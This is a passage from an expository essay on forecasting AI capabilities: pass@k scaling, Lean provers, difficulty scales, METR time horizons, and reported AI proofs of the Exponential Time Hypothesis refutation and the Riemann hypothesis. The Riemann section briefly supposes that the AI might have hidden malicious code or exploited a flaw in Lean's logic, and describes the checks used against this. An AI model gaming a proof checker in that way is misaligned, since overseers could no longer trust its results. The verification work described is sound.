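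Still, researchers had often cited Emoji Movie as an emergent ability, and with enough attempts it showed steady improvement among models that an ordinary test would have scored at zero. That is better evidence for the mirage argument on binary tasks than any result from edit distance. (On a different group of tasks, the curves bent away from the straight line.)

### Why extra attempts help less and less

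Success also grows with the number of attempts, and researchers have studied this growth as a scaling law. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 attempts per problem. The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. When they plotted the share of problems solved against the number of attempts on a logarithmic axis, models from the same family had similar S-shaped curves, shifted sideways. This means a weaker model needed roughly a fixed multiple of the stronger model's attempts to make the same gain.

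For many models and benchmarks, −log(share of problems solved within k attempts) falls as a power of k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is odd, because the chance of still having no success on any single problem shrinks exponentially. It is (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. The paper shows that the slower decline comes from the mix of problems. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average share still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. By then a problem with p = 0.5 would almost certainly have been solved, so nearly all the remaining problems have a tiny p. The paper proves that the power law appears only if the benchmark has enough such problems, in the right proportions.

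Results in Lean are consistent with this. On MiniF2F, a benchmark of high-school competition problems, *EconProver* (2025) found that going from 8 to 32 attempts raised one prover's accuracy by 6.1%, and going from 32 to 128 raised it by only 0.6%. PutnamBench is harder, with 672 problems from an undergraduate contest, and extra attempts go on paying there for longer. Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Pythagoras-Prover*, report these results for their specialised prover:

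| Attempts per theorem | Theorems proved, out of 672 |
|---|---|
| 32 | 48 |
| 64 | 59 |
| 1,024 | 88 |
| 2,048 | 93 |

Over the same range, from 32 to 2,048 attempts, the prover's score on MiniF2F rose only from 89.8% to 93.0%. Most of the theorems it still failed to prove must have success probabilities too small to detect in a few thousand attempts.

In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) use a small number of attempts to forecast how often a model would succeed at least once in a much larger number, k. They assume that the success probabilities across a benchmark follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it to the number of successes on each problem. They also give the hardest problems a larger share of the attempts, since those problems determine the success rate at large k. Their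 forecasts were more accurate than those from fitting a power law directly. But a beta distribution gives every problem some chance above zero, so the method assumes that enough attempts would solve every problem.

### When one attempt lasts for days

All these formulas treat attempts as interchangeable and independent. But recent provers use Lean's error messages to revise their work, so one attempt can range from a page of text to days of computation. *Seed-Prover* (2025) proved a 2022 IMO problem by revising each attempt up to 16 times, with a budget equivalent to 64 to 256 complete proofs. Without revision, it needed 8,192 attempts.

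In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) take this much further with a program, also called h1, that keeps a general-purpose model working on a Lean file until a validator accepts the proof or the money runs out. With GPT-5.5, it proved 670 of the 672 PutnamBench problems, with one attempt at each. Some of its successful attempts on various benchmarks ran for as long as 95 hours or included more than 1,000 rounds of reflection on what had failed.

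They also compared longer attempts with repeated ones on five open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. One long attempt with Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 82.5% of the time, at an average cost of $138 including failures. Reaching that rate with groups of three shorter attempts cost $202. At larger budgets, repetition reached higher success rates, so neither approach is always better. Every system in the comparison had solved each of these problems at least once, which inflates all of the success rates.

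The chance of success depends on the software and budget as well as the model. Moalla and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash in two programs on the same 100 PutnamBench problems, with the same $20 limit per problem. It solved 18 with an earlier program and 69 with h1, which lets the model edit its proof in small steps and search Lean's library. Anyone who changed both the model and the program between two tests could easily mistake a jump like this for an emergent ability.

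Long attempts also make it impractical to measure small success probabilities. An average attempt by Pythagoras-Prover is about 18,700 tokens, so 100,000 attempts at one theorem would take nearly 1.9 billion tokens. At h1's limit of $150 per attempt on the Erdős problems, 100,000 attempts could cost $15 million. Research systems therefore make only a handful of attempts at each hard problem. On a sixth Erdős problem, h1 failed all 16 attempts, which is compatible with a success probability of 17%. Every attempt ended because Lean ran out of time, so the failures may reflect the software more than the model. Cheaper provers could help. *Eureka* (2026) describes a public Lean service that spends $0.17 per PutnamBench problem, counting failed attempts.

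### Lucky guesses and faulty checkers

The more attempts a model makes, the more likely it is that a flawed checker will accept a bad proof. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one bad proof in 10,000. A test with 100 attempts probably wouldn't reveal this, but 100,000 attempts at a theorem the model cannot prove would yield about ten false successes. Leang and colleagues count a proof only if it compiles, contains no `sorry` or similar placeholder, and includes the original statement word for word. *Eureka*'s service runs a separate checking tool before it returns a result.

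The Lean statement can also be wrong, as in Buzzard's example of Fermat's Last Theorem. When Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on a collection of conjectures, it disproved the collection's version of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous theorem, because that version left out a necessary condition.

Checkers can also reject correct answers. Brown and colleagues ran known correct programs through the tests for 122 programming problems, and the tests for 35 of those problems rejected at least one correct program. In another experiment, Llama-3-70B failed all 10,000 attempts on only one of 128 grade-school word problems, and the official answer to that problem was wrong.

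Guessing is a problem when there are few possible answers. Picking at random among four options gives the right answer at least once in ten attempts 94% of the time. For this reason, *INFUSER* (2026) leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k results, and *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives credit only if the right answer appears significantly more often than by chance. Hu and colleagues restrict PassUntil to tasks where random guessing scores zero. They still had to drop films with titles like "It" from Emoji Movie, because models of every size produced those common words about equally often.

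Guessing rarely produces a proof, since random text practically never forms a valid one. Easy theorems are an exception, because a single Lean command can sometimes find the whole proof. *MathlibLemma* removed the statements that one such command, `aesop`, could prove immediately.

### One success in 100,000 attempts

Someone who dials a five-digit lock at random will open it about once in 100,000 tries, but nobody would say that this person knows the combination. Should we say that a model can prove a theorem if it succeeds that rarely?

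A model that proves a theorem once in 100,000 attempts will almost certainly fail on any single attempt, but it must have learned a great deal that is relevant. A program that picked 200 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would write any particular 200-token proof about once in 10^940 attempts. Even if the theorem had an enormous number of valid proofs, the program would succeed far less often than the model.

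Counting any success at all as an ability would also make the idea of emergence useless. Brown and colleagues note that a model that gives every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability will solve every problem given enough samples. If any success counted, even the smallest models would already have every ability, so none could emerge.

Sampling can't establish that a success probability is exactly zero. Eight models from the Pythia family solved none of Brown's competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts each. Their success probabilities might be one in a million or far too small ever to matter, and we can't tell which from these failures. The probability can be exactly zero when a program discards unlikely tokens. Chen and colleagues, for example, sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. Under those settings, a model couldn't write a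 proof that needed a token outside that group, although it might under others.

One remedy is to require a minimum success rate. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves on at least a fraction τ of its attempts. The paper shows that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with most of the weight on low ones. For k = 1,000, about 95% of the weight is on thresholds below 0.3%, so a high pass@1000 can come almost entirely from problems that the model rarely solves. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) limits k to 32, on the grounds that with a very large k, flawed reasoning is too likely to produce a right answer by chance.

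The number of attempts allowed can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems in a benchmark and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem 10% of the time. The first model has a pass@1 of 50% and the second has 10%, but with 256 attempts the first still scores 50% and the second scores nearly 100%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that further training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256.

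A rare success is useful in practice only if somebody can recognise it. Lean checks proofs automatically, so one valid proof among 100,000 attempts is as good as a proof found at once, apart from the extra computation, but without a checker it may be nearly worthless. When Brown and colleagues had Llama-3-8B answer competition mathematics problems, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts per problem raised the share with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. When they chose among the answers by majority vote or with a second model that scored them, the largest improvement in the share of problems answered correctly over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

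## Difficulty scales and single open conjectures

Repeated sampling measures one model on one theorem. To follow progress, researchers have to combine results from many models on many tasks, but the models have rarely all been tested on the same ones. Educational testers faced this problem with students who sat different exams. Their solution, item response theory, places test-takers and questions on one continuous scale.

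### Steep tasks and smooth averages

Every model gets an ability and every task gets a difficulty, in the same units. The standard formula is

success probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. Each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of success by e^slope, which is about 2.7 if the slope is 1. Researchers fit the abilities, difficulties and slopes to the recorded results. The scale is continuous even though each attempt either passes or fails.

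On such a scale, success on each task can rise steeply while the average over tasks rises smoothly. Imagine a benchmark of 101 theorems with difficulties 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 100, all with a slope of 1:

| Model's ability | Success on the theorem of difficulty 50 | Success on the theorem of difficulty 60 | Average over all 101 theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.005% | under 0.001% | 40% |
| 45 | 0.7% | under 0.001% | 45% |
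| 50 | 50% | 0.005% | 50% |
| 55 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 55% |
| 60 | 99.995% | 50% | 60% |

As ability rises from 45 to 55, the chance of proving the theorem of difficulty 50 rises from almost zero to almost 100%, but the average rises by only ten points. On a graph, the average would be nearly a straight line.

That line is straight because the imaginary authors chose theorems whose difficulties are evenly spread. If half the theorems had a difficulty of exactly 50 and the rest were spread evenly, the same ten points of ability would lift the average from 23% to 77%. So a smooth benchmark curve is weak evidence that models improve gradually at each task, and a jump may only mean that the tasks are unusually similar in difficulty.

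### Task length as difficulty

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. It then fits a logistic curve of each AI agent's success against task length. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the time horizon measures difficulty, and that agents usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

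When METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

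Estimates at the top of the scale are rough because few tasks are that long. The task set METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, only 31 of which took eight hours or more. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours on this set, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that these tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November set includes much longer tasks.

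Human time also leaves out much of what makes a task hard for a model. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally makes six attempts at each task. If GPT-5 had had an even chance on each of these tasks, it would have succeeded on all six attempts for only about one task in 64, and failed on all six for another one in 64. Its success probability was therefore probably close to 0 or 1 for many of the tasks, and the task's length wasn't enough to predict which. The smooth curve through the middle is largely an average of these two groups, much as in the imaginary benchmark.

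METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the same graph doesn't give a horizon for theorem proving. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

### Epoch AI's capabilities index

Epoch AI applies the item response formula to whole benchmarks, with a model's score in place of its success probability. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks. The index can compare two models with no benchmark in common by using other models that have scores on both models' benchmarks. The fit uses only scores, so the index doesn't assume that newer or larger models are better.

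Epoch AI fixes the units by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These numbers are arbitrary, and a model at 150 isn't 15% more capable than one at 130. ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, which tests machine learning on unusual data, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more points to go from an expected score of 20% to one of 80%, which is two thirds of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so the same improvement takes about 35 points, or nearly twice that gap.

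We can't tell from the slope whether ARC-AGI's puzzles each have a steep curve or are just closer together in difficulty than WeirdML's tasks.

The index also works poorly for extreme scores. Before fitting, Epoch AI changes any score below 0.1% to 0.1% and any score above 99.9% to 99.9%. A model that solves one theorem in 100,000 therefore looks the same as one that solves none. Epoch AI also includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, so people must keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

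*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks (2025)*, the paper behind the index, suggests using it to detect sudden accelerations in AI progress. Converting index points into practical abilities is more doubtful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from the index with figures from inside two AI companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The figures measure different things, because internal research is messier than benchmark tasks, and this difference is also why the conversion can mislead.

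### A limit that moved

Neither scale forecasts what a given amount of training compute will achieve. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tried to do this with about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026. To estimate the best performance developers could get from a base model by further training, they fitted a curve for each of six benchmarks that about 98% of models should score below. Each curve is a sigmoid, an S-shape that rises with the logarithm of compute and then levels off.

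They fitted the curve to one period's models and tested it on the next. On four of the benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The main exception was MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, where newer models beat the old limit too often. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated limits at the beginning and end of the period were:

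| Benchmark | Earliest limit | Latest limit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 15% | 52% |

Someone who took the early curve for mathematics as a law would have been badly wrong about what small models could ever do. The curve was smooth in compute in every period, but better training methods kept moving it. (A model of fixed size can also use more compute if its developers train it on more text, so the table doesn't hold compute constant.)

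Part of the rise might come from models having seen the problems before. Zhang and colleagues checked for this on a newer contest, AIME 2025, and found no clear sign of inflated scores. But they compared those scores with results on MATH-500, another selection of problems from MATH, so the check couldn't detect inflation in MATH itself. These problems also require only a final answer, and nobody has shown that the same curve would describe complete proofs.

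### What the average leaves out

If a model's ability rises from 55 to 60 in the imaginary benchmark, we can forecast that it will prove about five more theorems. We can also say which ones, but only because the example gave us every theorem's difficulty. In practice, researchers infer a theorem's difficulty from which models have already proved it. They therefore know least about the theorems that no model has proved, which are the ones they would most like to make predictions about.

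The formula also assumes that difficulty means the same thing for every model, so a model with higher ability should have a higher success probability on every task. The calculus exercises discussed earlier fit this assumption poorly, because GLM-5.2 beat Goedel-Prover on steps but lost to it on whole theorems. Unless that was chance, no single ability score can rank the two models correctly on both.

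Even when all the models fit on one scale, which tasks are harder can depend on the model's ability. Epoch AI's curves for ARC-AGI and WeirdML cross, although the two have the same official difficulty. A model rated 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML, while a model rated 150 should score 72% and 59%. ARC-AGI is therefore harder than WeirdML for weaker models but easier for stronger ones.

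Zhang and colleagues found that three underlying factors accounted for about 95% of the variation in scores across their benchmarks, and only the largest clearly rose with compute. A single scale may therefore be enough to describe general progress but still poorly predict whether a model can prove a particular theorem.

### Conjectures without a difficulty

An open conjecture is the extreme case, because no human or model has solved it. It therefore has neither the human solution times that METR's method needs nor the model successes that the item response method needs.

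Failures give a lower limit on a conjecture's difficulty. Suppose the best model has an ability of 50 and has failed 100 times to prove the conjecture. Its chance of success on each attempt is probably below 3%, so if the slope is 1, the difficulty is at least 53.5. But the difficulty could be 54, in which case the next model may well succeed, or it could be 540. We also don't know the slope, and we can't estimate it from similar tasks without knowing which tasks are similar.

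The conjecture might also be false, in which case anyone measuring progress by attempts at a proof would record only zeros, however able the models became. In October 2026, an AI system refuted a conjecture that many computer scientists had relied on.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999. It concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has n switches and a list of rules. Each rule gives a position for each of three switches and is satisfied if at least one of them is in its given position. The question is whether some setting of the switches satisfies every rule.

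Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ steps. Cleverer methods were faster, but their running time still grew exponentially. The hypothesis was that this is unavoidable: for some constant c greater than 0, every method needs at least about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. In *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, Cook (2026) says the hypothesis doesn't hold.

OpenAI announced the refutation on 26 October 2026. Its model had found a method that solves the puzzle in subexponential time: for every c above 0, it takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough. The method also counts how many settings work. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the result doesn't settle whether P equals NP. A subexponential method can still be far slower than the polynomial-time method that P = NP would require.

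OpenAI checked the proof in Lean. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider examined the formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, though with a weaker time bound than the paper's. The weaker bound is still subexponential, which is enough to refute ETH.

People also had to make sense of the argument. OpenAI asked Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, to lead this work, according to *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, a news report from *China Science Daily* (许, 2026). He recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi themselves. OpenAI didn't pay the group or ask for confidentiality. Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable, so the group prepared a clearer one before the release.

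Szeider also calculated how large a puzzle must be before the new method beats trying every setting. The version in the main text needs at least 2^(10¹⁰) switches. A version in an appendix gives no improvement below 2^131071 switches and rules, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store a puzzle that large. The natural continuous metric for progress on 3-SAT is how fast programs solve real examples, and the new method does not improve that speed.

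### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof that Alpöge released on 20 November covers the Riemann hypothesis and a generalisation of it. He published only the Lean code. Alpöge explained, according to Torres, that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The journalist Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks the code is probably longer than all the Lean ever written by hand.

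Because nobody had read the proof, the checking had to rule out some unusual failures. The Lean and Mathlib communities put the statement of the hypothesis in a separate file that used only Mathlib, so nothing in Alpöge's code could change its meaning. They ran the checkers on an exported copy of the proof that couldn't execute hidden malicious code. Two of the checkers have formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof, which also addresses the worry that the AI had exploited a flaw in Lean's logic.

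Continuous progress on the problem was also a poor guide. The Lean check up to height 10⁸ that theHigherGeometer publicised contributed nothing to Alpöge's argument. The argument adapts a method that had already worked for a related problem about functions.

It is hard to say what success probability this result implies, or for which system. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Alpöge says that he had been trying to combine two ideas from a simplified setting and guided Claude to the right analogy, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. His timeline runs from an OpenAI result on 6 October to the generalised proof on 16 November. Torres cites a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts these months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Even if we count the whole collaboration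 as one attempt, its success is compatible with any success probability above about 5%.

A reported success may also reflect selection. If AI companies tried a thousand open problems with a 0.1% chance of success on each, they should expect about one success, and we would hear mostly about that one. The AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that success can no longer be dismissed as easy pickings, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the result to watch for. Naming it in advance does rule out choosing the target afterwards, but we still don't know how many attempts failed, or how much easier the problem was for an AI than its reputation suggested.

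### What forecasters expected

Just before the announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035. In July they had expected one in the 2040s. Mowshowitz notes that many of them rarely update their numbers, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, but still well after 2026. Claude did no better when asked about a 40-day window, giving a probability of 0.05% and calling anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

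One surprise isn't enough to judge how bad these forecasts were, since a central estimate of 2035 leaves some chance of a proof in 2026. A forecast by Cotra, on a scale made from many tasks, is a useful comparison. In January 2026, she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40 hours. She soon decided that this was much too conservative, and a working week is near the top of her range. But her central estimate was too low by a factor of less than two, and she had a trend to extrapolate, while forecasters of the Riemann hypothesis had nothing comparable.

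Within a week of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a prediction market's probability that somebody would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz considers that an overreaction, although he thinks 5% was too low. The proof is a good reason to raise the estimate, but working out by how much would require knowing how much harder P versus NP is than the Riemann hypothesis, and nobody has a difficulty scale that includes both.

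## Abilities that stay absent under continuous metrics

On some tasks, researchers have used continuous metrics and still found no progress below a certain point. On others, they found progress that speeds up in a way compounding can't explain. The mirage argument suggests that careful measurement will usually find some trace of progress in weaker models, as it did on Emoji Movie once researchers sampled enough answers. If weaker models always showed such a trace, success on unsolved tasks would be much easier to forecast.

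### A threshold at a loss of 2.2

The best-known evidence comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, in which Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on 12 datasets. Copies with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size.

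On eight of the datasets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. Two of these four, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, are collections of exam questions. The other two are GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and a Chinese translation of it. The shared threshold is surprising because these datasets differ in both language and answer format.

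MMLU accuracy is a pass/fail score, so Du and colleagues rescored the saved models on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the right option and the Brier score. Performance rose above chance at the same loss as before. The probability of the right option is a good test because it gives credit for partial knowledge. If a model gave the right option a probability of 30% and a wrong one 35%, its accuracy on that question would be zero, but the 30% would still be better than the 25% expected by chance with four options.

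The experiment can't rule out very small gains above the threshold, because luck alone can move a guesser's accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points either way on MMLU's 14,042 test questions and by about 2.3 on the 1,346 questions from C-Eval. The rescoring also left out the word problems, where a model has to reason through several steps and gets credit only for the final answer, so compounding across those steps could still explain the flat stretch there.

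Du and colleagues describe performance as staying at chance while loss is above 2.2 and improving as loss falls below it. On a graph, this is a flat line that bends upwards at the threshold without a jump. Of the two properties of emergence, this pattern therefore has unpredictability but not much sharpness. Someone who had tested models with losses of 2.6, 2.4 and 2.3 would have seen about 25% on MMLU each time, with no sign that scores would improve. With results at 2.1 and 2.0 as well, they could have started to extrapolate.

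The threshold isn't a model size either, since even the 1.5-billion-parameter model crossed it after enough training.

### Why a better Brier score can mean nothing

The Brier score did improve before the threshold, which looks like the early progress that the mirage argument predicts. To see why it isn't, we need the version that Du and colleagues used, which adds up the squared errors over all the options:

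Brier score = (1 − probability of the right option)² + the sum of the squared probabilities of the wrong options

Lower Brier scores are better. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model that always gives option A 100% scores 0 when A is right, which happens a quarter of the time, and 2 otherwise, so it averages 1.5. If it switched to spreading its probability evenly, it would halve its Brier score without getting any better at identifying the right answer.

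No model that ignores the questions can do better than 0.75. Multiplying out the square gives

Brier score = 1 − 2 × (probability of the right option) + the sum of all the squared probabilities

If the model ignores the question and the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters, the probability it gives the right option averages 1/4. Its average Brier score is then 0.5 plus the sum of the four squared probabilities. That sum is smallest, at 0.25, when all four probabilities are equal, so the lowest possible score is 0.75. A fall towards 0.75 may therefore show only that the model has become less confident in its guesses.

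A score above 0.75 doesn't prove that a model is guessing, though. A model that was always certain and was right 40% of the time would score 1.2. Accuracy and the probability assigned to the right option were also at chance, so Du and colleagues can conclude that their models were guessing.

They apply the same reasoning to the mirage paper's result for LaMDA, where jumps disappeared under the Brier score. They suspect that the mirage paper divided each score by the number of options, which would make the chance score 0.25 for two options, 0.19 for four and 0.16 for five. If so, only the largest LaMDA model beat chance on the four tasks in the graph. Most of the smooth improvement would then have come from models that did no better than guessing, which would greatly weaken this part of the case against emergence.

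### Tasks where the loss itself bends

Wei and colleagues had already looked at the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA showed a jump. On all six, loss improved while the ordinary scores were still close to chance, so the smaller models were learning something. But on the three tasks where the model writes out its answer (arithmetic with an altered rule, unscrambling words, and transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet), the loss curve also has a kink at the model size where the score jumps. In his reply to critics, Wei singles out transliteration, where the kink is large and breaks the earlier trend.

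An elbow in a loss curve is a point where the loss starts to fall faster as model size increases. A pass/fail cut-off can't cause an elbow, because loss has no such cut-off. An elbow also doesn't fit a single power law, under which each tenfold increase in size reduces the loss by less than the one before.

Wei and colleagues also took three tasks with written answers and plotted every metric BIG-Bench provides for them, including several that give partial credit. All the metrics rose sharply at the same scale. This is weaker evidence than the elbow, because some of these metrics still compound errors slightly. BLEU, for example, counts a run of words only if every word in it is right.

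In the other three tasks, which are multiple-choice, the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together at first, then separated at about the scale where accuracy rose. A graph of only the right answer's probability would not have shown the separation.

Wei's reply also cites tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes before it rises sharply. Compounding alone can't produce that pattern, because p^L rises whenever p does.

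### A test for acceleration

Even a dramatic rise in accuracy may just be steady improvement. Berti and colleagues object that in the mirage paper's own data, with the extra test questions, GPT-3's accuracy on longer sums still rose from below 10% to nearly 100%, and that a logarithmic axis makes this rise look gradual. They also cite results for three-digit addition, where models with 6 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters scored 1%, 8% and 80%.

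We can check the addition figures against the task scaling law, under which log(−log(success probability)) is a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of model size. A line through the first two results predicts about 72% for the largest model. Because the 1% is rounded, the prediction could be anywhere from 63% to 81%. The jump from 8% to 80% is thus roughly what steady improvement would produce.

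Hu and colleagues used the same graph to look for real acceleration in progress. The line slopes downwards because −log(success probability) shrinks as models improve. It gets steeper if progress accelerates, making the curve concave, and flattens if progress slows, making it convex. They proved that compounding can bend the line only into a convex curve.

Suppose a task has several steps, all of which have to succeed, and the success probability of each follows the scaling law at its own rate. Write x for the logarithm of model size, and for step i let

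k_i = −log(success probability of step i) = c_i × e^(−α_i × x)

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps means adding these logarithms, so −log(success probability of the whole task) is k₁ + k₂ + … . The slope of the logarithm of that sum is

slope = −(α₁k₁ + α₂k₂ + …) / (k₁ + k₂ + …)

Apart from the minus sign, this is an average of the rates α, weighted by each step's share of the remaining loss. As the model grows, the steps with the highest rates make up less of the remaining loss. The weight moves to the slower steps, so the average rate falls and the line flattens. The line stays straight if all the steps improve at the same rate, and it never gets steeper.

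Now suppose a model has several ways to do the task, each following the scaling law, and its success probability is that of the best one. On the graph, each way is a straight line, log c_i − α_i × x, and the best way at a given size is the lowest line. A line that starts above another and later drops below it must be falling faster, so the curve gets steeper each time the best way changes. The curve is therefore concave.

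Here is an invented example of each case. On the left, a task needs two steps, whose values of −log(success probability) start at 8 and 2. Each tenfold increase in size divides the first value by 10 and the second by 2. On the right, either of two methods is enough. Their values start at 6 and 40, and each tenfold increase divides the first by 2 and the second by 10.

| Relative model size | Both steps needed: −log(success) | Success probability | Better of two methods: −log(success) | Success probability |
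|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.005% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 17% | 3 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.58 | 56% | 0.4 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 77% | 0.04 | 96% |

Both columns of success probabilities would look like emergence on an ordinary graph. Successive tenfold increases in model size divide −log(success) by shrinking factors in the left column (5.6, 3.1 and 2.2) and by growing factors in the right (2, 7.5 and 10). Hu and colleagues call the second pattern accelerated emergence, meaning that success grows faster with model size than the standard scaling law predicts.

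### Five concave curves out of eight

They looked for this pattern in eight BIG-Bench tasks that test whether a model can pick up an unfamiliar rule from four examples. One task is to rewrite 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!, and another is to reverse a list of letters. They again used PassUntil, with up to 100,000 attempts per question, on models of at most 2.4 billion parameters.

Five of the eight curves were concave. On the other three tasks, at least one of the two smallest models never succeeded, so those curves lack their first points. If a model fails all 100,000 attempts at each of 20 questions, its average success probability is probably below 1.5 in a million, but it could be far lower. A much lower value would make the curve start steeply and then flatten, which would point towards compounding. These three tasks are therefore not evidence for either side.

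The five concave curves are evidence, though not strong evidence, against the simplest version of the mirage argument, in which independent steps each improve according to the scaling law. Each task had only 20 questions, and when success is rare, one or two easy questions can dominate the average. The models were tiny even by 2023 standards. Some of the curves are also uneven, and Hu and colleagues note but do not explain a trend in the wrong direction on a task with two-digit sums.

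Hu and colleagues' explanation is that a model contains several circuits, groups of components that each carry out a computation, and that a more effective circuit takes over as models grow. To test this, they fitted a blend of two straight lines to the results, and it matched better than a single line. The blend would be expected to match better anyway, because it has four adjustable numbers instead of two and there were at most seven models to fit. They call this validation superficial, and they didn't look inside the models for the circuits.

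Other causes could produce the same bend. As we saw earlier, weaker models tend to fall further below p^L than stronger ones on long tasks, because their errors aren't independent. Success would then rise faster than the law predicts, even if no new circuit had formed. These answers are short, so this may not be what happened here, but we can't tell from the curve alone.

Whatever the cause of a concave curve, a straight line fitted to small models would underestimate the larger ones, and forecasters could not tell from the early results by how much.

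### Replications and rebuttals

Du and colleagues couldn't check their threshold on other people's models because the largest model in the public Pythia family never beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and Meta hadn't released the intermediate versions of LLaMA. Later work on simpler tasks doesn't check the threshold either, but it shows an ability that appears late under a continuous metric. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained small models to continue sequences of points and scored them by squared error, a natural continuous metric for the task. Each input switched between several labelled sequences. The ability to resume a sequence from its label emerged well into training, much later than the ability to continue it once the first resumed point had appeared.

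*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and tested whether models could recall facts such as a person's birthplace or employer. Recall changed abruptly with model size and with the share of biographies in the mixture. Berti and colleagues report that both transitions remained when the researchers measured loss instead of correct answers. (*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports abrupt switches under continuous probabilities too, but within single training runs.)

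Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) present the strongest challenge to the loss threshold in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*. They took models trained mainly on English and trained them further on Basque, either alone or with 20% English text mixed in. Perplexity in the table is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

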